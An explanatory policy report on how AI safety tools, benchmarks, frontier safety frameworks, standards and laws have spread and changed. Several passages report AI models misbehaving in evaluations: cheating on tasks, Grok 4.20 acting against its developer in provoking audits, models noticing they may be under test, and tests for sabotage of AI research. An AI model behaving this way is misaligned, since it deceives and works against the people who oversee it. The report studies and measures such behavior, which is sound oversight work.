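The best evidence of Inspect's adoption comes from organisations that gave up their own software for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, switched after a three-month trial and gave its reasons in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo thought moving its existing tests might take weeks, and it would lose some control over design. But it expected Inspect to gain features that would take months to build alone, and it had found it painful to share tests with partners who used different software. It also called Inspect a Schelling point, meaning a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. METR has switched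 as well, and it recommends Inspect for new projects on the page for its earlier tool, *Vivaria*.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also runs its evaluations on Inspect. It has added a check in which several models read the logs and flag tasks where the tested model cheated. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, it used Inspect's built-in agent, so a default set by a British agency shaped the American test. Although a government started Inspect, these organisations chose to use it, much as firms choose to adopt ISO/IEC 27001.

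There is less evidence about AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that one developer used Inspect to test for cyberattack skills, and Anthropic built its own testing tool, Petri, on Inspect.

Inspect leaves the most important decisions to the evaluator. CAISI set its own limits on how much text DeepSeek V4 could process. It thinks such limits, along with differences in prompts and agent software, probably explain why its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The choice of tests mattered too. V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's selection, which included unpublished tests.

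Comparing evaluation results across tools is still difficult. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats for reporting results, and Inspect's logs are incompatible with those of other evaluation software. The researchers have written converters to a common format, but they point out that nobody has enough reason to build such infrastructure alone.

### Automated audits of behavior

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models for bad behavior rather than ability. A researcher describes a situation, such as an agent discovering that its employer is doing something harmful. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and other faults.

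Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from Anthropic's competitor xAI, reports an audit with an internal tool based on Petri 2.0. Less than a year earlier, xAI had drawn criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a system card.

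xAI wrote its own scenarios, so readers can't compare its results directly with Anthropic's. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for the previous two models. These situations were meant to provoke such behavior, so the figures do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. xAI also had to decide for itself what rate was acceptable.

xAI may have stopped doing alignment audits. The contents lists of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) include tests of honesty and sycophancy but no alignment audit, though xAI may only have stopped giving the audits their own section.

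Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. An add-on for version 3.0 can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. In 9% of xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that the model could also notice without mentioning it.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see Petri's results as neutral. One of Meridian's founders created Inspect, which Meridian also helps develop. The Decoder reports that Petri is based on Inspect. If so, a fault in Inspect could affect audits run with Petri, even by people who never chose to use Inspect.

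### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that labels messages as acceptable or not. Meta released one of the best known, Llama Guard, in December 2023, and Hakan Inan, Kartikeya Upasani and colleagues described it in a paper of the same name. A developer places it between the user and a chatbot. Llama Guard takes the user's message and a list of prohibited subjects, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category. The developer's software then blocks the message or lets it through. Llama Guard can check the chatbot's reply in the same way.

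A small company can therefore filter harmful requests without collecting thousands of examples and training its own classifier. It also gets Meta's list of prohibited subjects, which had six categories in the first version, including violence, weapons and self-harm. Developers can rewrite the list, but the classifier may be less accurate on subjects that Meta did not train it for. They also have to decide what to do about mistakes, since a strict filter blocks some harmless questions and a loose one lets some harmful ones through.

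Other organisations have built on Llama Guard, which is better evidence of use than downloads. Nvidia researchers trained it further to make their own classifier, Aegis. Google and IBM have released similar classifiers, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. It is much harder to find out how many products use any of these classifiers, because companies need not disclose their filters. Leading developers can also afford to build their own. Anthropic, for example, published research on Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 but did not release the classifiers. Downloadable classifiers probably matter most to smaller companies.

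### Shared safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a way of scoring a model's answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, published a trial version of such a benchmark in April 2024. Its testers sent each model more than 43,000 prompts and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. The full version, AILuminate, followed in December. It covers 12 types of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and grades each system from "Poor" to "Excellent", partly by comparing it with reference models.

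MLCommons and Meta also influenced each other's defaults. Meta based the categories of Llama Guard 2 on MLCommons' list of hazards, so developers who installed that version and didn't change its settings were using the consortium's definition of harm, perhaps without knowing it.

MLCommons itself tested models from several large companies and published the grades, so the grades do not show that the companies use AILuminate in their own decisions. Anyone using AILuminate still has to decide whether its 12 hazards fit the product and what grade is good enough. The grades are for chatbot replies, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would sabotage its user's work.

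Developers' own reports are better evidence that shared benchmarks have spread. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on several created by outside researchers, including WMDP, which asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 also include WMDP. But xAI used a modified version of MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and later cards list "MASK-Rectified". Companies that report results under the same benchmark name may therefore not have run the same test.

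Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Between Rigor and Reality*. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies, on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviewees hoped their benchmarks would help people compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any model developer had adopted it.

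The participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on internal methods they could keep adapting, such as studying user logs and having people try to provoke bad behavior. One participant suspected that companies often publicize safety benchmarks for public relations.

Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, although all of them knew that benchmarks go out of date, for example when models train on the published questions or all start to score very well. Updating takes time and new data, and a developer who hears nothing from users has little reason to do it. An old benchmark can therefore stay in use after its results no longer mean much.

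Five interviews can't show what is typical, especially since Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media. The xAI cards show that at least one frontier developer runs published benchmarks. Both findings could be true if companies make decisions using private tests but report public benchmarks because readers recognise them.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the clearest example of something spreading quickly through shared tools. It affects how safely agents reach people's data and accounts, though it is not itself a safety practice. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent tools, such as one for reading a calendar or sending an email. Before MCP, developers often had to connect each AI application to each service separately, so ten applications and 100 services could need 1,000 connections. With a common format,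 each application and each service needs only one piece of software, or 110 in all.

After OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, developers could write one server for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 73,338 potential servers on public sites by February 2026, 15 months after Anthropic released MCP. After removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers with no clear description of their tools, 19,388 remained, with 177,436 tools in total. Bucknall and colleagues compare the larger server count with the growth of the internet, which took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

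Downloads are a poor measure of how much people use these servers. Stein could match only 3,854 of them to download figures, which count installations and miss many servers that run remotely. The official servers published by companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub are better evidence of adoption. Still, the download figures suggest that tools that let agents change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months, so weak security could now do more damage.

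MCP's designers added most of its protections for remote servers after developers had begun to use it.

| Version of MCP | Rules on access to remote servers |
|---|---|
| **November 2024** | No requirement to check who was connecting |
| **March 2025** | Optional authorisation through OAuth, a common way to give a program limited access to an account; automatic registration of new programs recommended |
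| **June 2025** | Servers must check that a permission was meant for them |
| **November 2025** | A different registration method preferred; the older one kept for compatibility |

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 remote servers in operation. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

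Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in every one. Of these, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in how they registered new programs, which in many cases could help an attacker get into a user's account. The sample was not random. The researchers chose servers that offered automatic registration and could be tested from outside, so the figure is weak evidence about servers that register programs by hand. Such problems also occur outside MCP. An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers had left at least one known threat unaddressed.

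Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers often chose automatic registration because ready-made OAuth software already included it. Many seem to have built just enough to make the connection work and left out some security checks. Bucknall and colleagues add that the method required expertise many server developers lacked. MCP's maintainers could recommend a better method in November 2025, but removing the old one would have cut off programs that still depended on it.

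Defaults in the official software kits are even harder to avoid. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported a weakness in how these kits start servers on a user's own computer. Developers who built on the kits had inherited it. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the design assumes that the settings on the user's computer are trustworthy. It said application makers should add their own safeguards. This position is consistent with MCP's design, but it leaves thousands of developers to solve the same problem separately. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer updated it.

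Shared tools spread their defaults, good or bad, and a default becomes harder to change as more people build on it. Defaults could also spread better security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server, much as browsers warn about unencrypted pages. Someone would first have to define what a server must do to count as verified.

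## How did frontier safety frameworks spread, and what was copied?

METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and eleven other companies had published their own by the end of 2025. Much of this spread looks like copying, but governments also took an interest early, and most of the twelve companies published only after an international summit had called for such documents. The companies copied the structure of one another's frameworks much more closely than the best commitments in them.

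### Who published when, and why

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. In a later version, Anthropic wrote that it hoped other companies would use the policy as a prototype. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

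Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both rivals' frameworks. That is plausible, since they used the same structure, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence. Governments were also involved by then. Britain had published a guide to safety processes for frontier developers in October 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework came out four days before the AI Seoul Summit.

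At that summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. The commitments were voluntary, but the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the sixteen already had detailed policies, so the governments were promoting a practice that companies had started.

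Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gives the dates in this table. The last column is a judgement based on the timing.

| First version | Company | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **19 September 2023** | Anthropic | METR's idea |
| **18 December 2023** | OpenAI | Anthropic's example, perhaps also the British guide |
| **17 May 2024** | Google DeepMind | Two rivals' examples and the coming summit |
| **June–July 2024** | Naver, Magic | Earlier examples and the Seoul commitments |
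| **3–17 February 2025** | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere, Nvidia | The Seoul deadline |

Seven companies published safety frameworks within 15 days, just before or after the Paris summit. The summit deadline probably explains the timing, since copying alone would hardly produce such a cluster. Copying better explains what the frameworks said, because the companies had five earlier examples to work from.

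Four more companies signed later, making twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adds that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. All twelve companies with frameworks were signatories. This suggests that the promise mattered, although companies that already intended to write a framework would have found it easier to sign. Laws in Europe and California now require some developers to have frameworks, so recent revisions are weaker evidence of copying.

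### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and finds nine recurring elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| **Safeguards on how people can use a model** | 12 |
| **Internal or external oversight** | 12 |
| **A process for updating the framework** | 12 |
| **Protection of model weights against theft** | 11 |
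| **Capability thresholds** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | 9 |
| **When and how often to test** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 |
| **Testing that brings out a model's full abilities** | 7 |

The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, which give the other frameworks their if-then structure. The others mostly cover the same risks, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also set nearly the same threshold for biological weapons, which is whether a model would enable someone with only basic scientific training to make one.

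The frameworks differ more in their details. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta's 2025 framework used a narrower criterion, whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both ran the same tests. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied more than the others on benchmark scores.

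The frameworks also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals of their own, whereas Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, focuses on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It leaves out models that copy themselves because it considers the research on that risk immature.

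METR records whether a framework contains an element, not how firm the commitment is. For example, eight companies describe conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues find that most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing, such as "may consider". The table therefore shows that the outline of a framework has spread among twelve companies, but not that they have made the same promises.

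### The clause on rivals

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does not have comparable ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this provision through the versions of Anthropic's policy, and Zhu and Stelling and colleagues describe the equivalent provisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Version | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023)** | Loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe |
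| **Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024)** | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| **OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025)** | Adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable ones |
| **Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025)** | Consider how much risk its model adds to that of competitors' models when deciding on deployment |

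OpenAI attached conditions. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the problem in version 3, published in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the new structure, which has two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it cannot commit to alone. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, explain that under version 2 Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had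 weaker ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals have strong ones or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three such cases:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. "Highly capable" is a very high bar, roughly that the model could do the work of a top research team.
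- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The last of these is a written promise to imitate. It could help good safeguards spread, although Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough and whether the cost is comparable.

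The dates are consistent with OpenAI and Google DeepMind copying the clause from Anthropic, but all three companies face the same competitors and could have thought of it separately. The clause is also easy to adopt, since it doesn't burden the company as most safeguards do, and it is useful even if no other company has one.

Stelling and colleagues warn that under such clauses, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the rest falls too. A single developer that releases a dangerous model without safeguards could give several others permission to relax theirs. They also report the counterargument of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry group, that a careful company may lose ground to a careless one if thresholds never change.

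### How little companies copied from the best

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into four equally weighted groups. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

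Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is based on other industries, which have had decades to develop their practices.

Comparing the companies with one another avoids that problem. Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated the overall score of a framework that matched all of these best scores. They call this overall score the peer ceiling.

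| Group of criteria | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Safeguards and monitoring** | 21% | 54% |
| **Identifying risks** | 16% | 47% |
| **Analysing risks and setting limits** | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median just by copying commitments that its peers had already published. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could also copy banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk officers, audits and board committees. The lower ceiling for analysing risks suggests a different problem, that no company had a strong method for others to copy. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would tolerate.

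Some companies also went further than the leaders instead of just copying them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance and set up a committee of executives to manage risk. Nvidia promised regular safety drills. Microsoft subjected its framework to independent internal audit, a criterion on which seven companies scored zero.

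Leading developers may have paid little attention to smaller ones because managers tend to copy prestigious peers. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without dangerous models can more easily write an ambitious framework because it is under less pressure to carry it out. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which makes G42's good results on SaferAI's criteria less surprising.

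The scores measure only written commitments. A company can score well for thresholds that are far too high, and can lose points for not writing down good practices that it follows. It can also fail to keep its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

Some of the scores are also out of date. In 2025 all twelve companies scored zero on letting external evaluators publish their findings freely. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework allows external reviewers of its risk reports to publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic has to commission such reviews only in certain circumstances.

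### Changes that companies did not point out

A company can copy a commitment in one version of its framework and drop it in the next. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore compared successive versions and checked whether the companies told readers what had changed in each revision.

Seven of the twelve companies had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions. A commitment is any statement, however weak, that the company will do something. Zhu counted a change as material, rather than as rewording, if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

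A company's account could be a list of changes, an announcement or both. Zhu labelled a change "announced" if someone who read only the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, it was "partially announced". If the account did not mention it even in general terms, it was "silent". The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

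strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118 of 392). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for those.

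OpenAI promised in its first framework to keep giving external researchers and governments access to models for testing. The second framework left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and its list of twelve changes didn't mention this. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". It removed the number and the dates, but announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open about a larger change, telling readers that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

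Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, including a long explanation of why it was loosening its commitments, but Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes were silent or only partially announced. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions. Zhu proposes that companies be required to list each material change.

Zhu also found that 306 existing commitments changed materially across all twelve revisions, and 230 of them (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Frameworks lost many of their old promises, but they did not necessarily become weaker overall. Each change also counts equally, whether it removes a promise to pause or adds a new report.

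The biggest limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and Zhu settled disputed cases using Zhu's own rules. This process tests whether different models apply the rules consistently, but not whether the rules are sensible or another person would agree. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote some of the documents.

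The coders agreed well on whether and how a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. On that question, agreement between Zhu's codes and those of two other Claude models was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

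When Zhu counted whole sections with at least one material change, instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The main figures also omit the five revisions for which Anthropic published marked-up copies, so they probably overstate the share of changes that go unannounced across all revisions. Nobody has calculated the rate for other kinds of corporate policy, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

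### Does weakening mean bad faith?

Some of the weakening looks like learning. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six because its staff had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. Later it found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

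Other changes may be tidier drafting. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which gives readers less information but doesn't necessarily change who makes the decision. Companies also move material into other documents, but Zhu found only eight such moves, and excluding them does not change the 75% figure. Microsoft now plans to review its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, citing regulatory obligations.

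The timing of one change is more suspicious. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published the following month, omitted the thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because its model had crossed them, but a reader of the final version would not know that the draft had contained them.

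Zhu thinks the overall pattern fits decoupling, a gap between a practice's outward form and its substance. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakened commitments but only 52% of strengthened ones, whereas mere oversight should have affected both kinds about equally. The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%, because companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether but were vaguer about the weakenings they mentioned. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that the writers may have been keener to describe new features.

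Weakening a promise can also reduce decoupling if the company was never going to keep it. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would really have paused under its old policy. They also describe Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so burdensome. They disliked version 3 at first but came to think that honesty about its limits was better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

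This defence has drawbacks. Many readers thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Even a public promise that a company would be tempted to break also makes it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zhu's counts for the next revisions at four companies are mixed.

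| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta, April 2026** | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| **Google DeepMind, April 2026** | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| **xAI, June 2026** | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| **Naver, July 2026** | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened, while xAI and Naver did the opposite. Some of these companies had probably started their revisions before Anthropic published version 3, so the table is weak evidence about whether that version influenced them.

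The three explanations apply to different companies and different changes. Anthropic did not list every change, but it gave detailed reasons for its largest retreat, so concealment is an unlikely explanation. xAI gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether its changes reflect learning or convenience.

### Have frameworks changed a release decision?

Frameworks have influenced the safeguards companies put on their models. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content in order to comply with its policy, and it switched on the full set of stronger protections in May 2025. This is the clearest account of a framework affecting a release, though it comes from the company. Anthropic might have built something similar anyway, perhaps more slowly.

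OpenAI faced a harder case in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development. In August, the company announced new safeguards that would guide the pace of development in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The framework was only part of the reason, because OpenAI cited both early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face. The company also did more than publish a document, since the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

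Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said Astra would need stronger safeguards, and has since released it. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, as with the biological safeguards of 2025.

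That is partly how frameworks are supposed to work, since a company may proceed once its safeguards are good enough, but it makes their influence hard to measure. A company that adds safeguards and then releases a model may have followed its framework strictly, or it may have decided to release the model first and then found safeguards it could call sufficient. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, just as Astra was approaching the highest threshold. The timing alone does not show whether the rewrite would make the rules stricter or easier to meet.

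A framework also needs staff who can carry it out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, weeks before it announced the new safeguards for Astra. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

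## What have formal standards and laws changed?

Formal standards have had little visible effect on how frontier developers handle severe risks. Laws have had more effect, mostly by requiring documents that the leading companies were already publishing and by letting authorities punish false statements about them. California and the European Union both built their rules around frontier safety frameworks, so their effect depends heavily on what companies choose to write in those frameworks.

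### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known formal standard for AI. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. To get a certificate, the organisation hires an outside auditor, who examines whether it assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. Certified organisations include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian IT company Infosys.

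A certificate does not mean that any model is safe, because the standard contains no capability thresholds or tests that a model must pass, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. An auditor could certify a company that carefully follows a poor policy. But the auditor at least checks whether staff follow the policy, which no outsider does for most frontier safety frameworks.

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that companies had adopted few international AI standards other than ISO/IEC 42001. The interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents from industry groups and government institutes. In some industries a few dominant buyers can make their suppliers get certified, but AI models have customers in every sector and no buyer has that much power over the developers.

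### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Companies do not have to follow the resulting standards, but if a company does, regulators will presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

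The standards were due in April 2025, but the first draft was not ready for public comment until that October. Roberts and Ziosi report that the European committees will reuse some international standards but found others inadequate for the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage risks to its own aims, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. National delegations also had to agree on how to turn those rights into technical requirements, which few standards engineers had done before.

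Companies were supposed to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment came into force that postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies needed the standards first. Like the 1988 American order to buy OSI products, the Act set a date that depended on others having the necessary specifications ready by then.

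The United States has taken a lighter approach. In February 2026 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports standards written by industry, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, such as how to verify whose agent is using a website. Companies may find these standards more attractive than most safety standards, since agents are more useful when they work with many services. But developers can adopt a common format quickly and still neglect its security, as happened with the Model Context Protocol.

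### Which questions formal bodies should take on

Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" questions, on which experts already largely agree, and leave "leading-edge" ones to more agile organisations. ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard. It has faster procedures, but these allow less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

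Wider participation can slow the work further. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process, and people who attend irregularly tend to reopen questions that others had nearly settled. Large technology companies can pay staff to work on standards full-time and place them on several national committees, each of which has one vote. OpenAI and some other AI companies mostly stay away. Unlike internet equipment, their products work without a common standard, so they have less reason to learn the procedures.

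For frontier AI, Roberts and Ziosi suggest that a formal standard could require companies to evaluate their models and could describe how to organise that work, while a consortium such as MLCommons or a government AI safety institute would supply the tests and update them as models change. MLCommons already has a formal link to ISO's AI committee, but the safety institutes' relations with ISO appear weak.

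Roberts and Ziosi asked mainly about standards for fairness in language models, which they do not present as typical of AI standards. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise internationally. One interviewee noted that a common American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Experts in different countries may find it easier to agree on how to test whether a model can help build a weapon, though the problem of speed would remain.

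Cihon argued for formal standards in 2019. The groups behind popular AI software can get their tools adopted worldwide, but they have no experience of monitoring or enforcing rules. International standards bodies have that experience, and governments accept them as legitimate. Once they approve a standard, governments can refer to it in laws, purchasing rules and treaties. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. Cihon also thought shared standards could build trust between rival developers, because a public commitment to one would reveal something about a company's practices without exposing its research.

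*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (Fort, 2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help write such standards because they have technical staff, can bring companies together, and belong to governments.

The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Cihon urged AI developers to get involved before the negotiations became more contentious, while Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to wait for agreement. But Cihon also suggested that experts could develop some standards independently and then hand them to an international body, much as JSON's users did. That works if companies want the practice anyway. Roberts and Ziosi point out that most AI safety standards need pressure from regulators or customers, so waiting for companies to adopt them voluntarily could take a very long time.

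### What California requires of a framework

California passed SB 53 without waiting for a formal standard. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, and the law leaves most of the framework's content to them.

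The law only requires a developer to describe how it uses national and international standards and industry-consensus practices, as with the other subjects on its list. It does not name any standard that a company must follow or specify who decides when the industry has reached a consensus. A company could apparently comply by saying that it follows very few standards. The requirement could still bring future standards into the frameworks, because a developer that ignored a respected one would find its description awkward to write.

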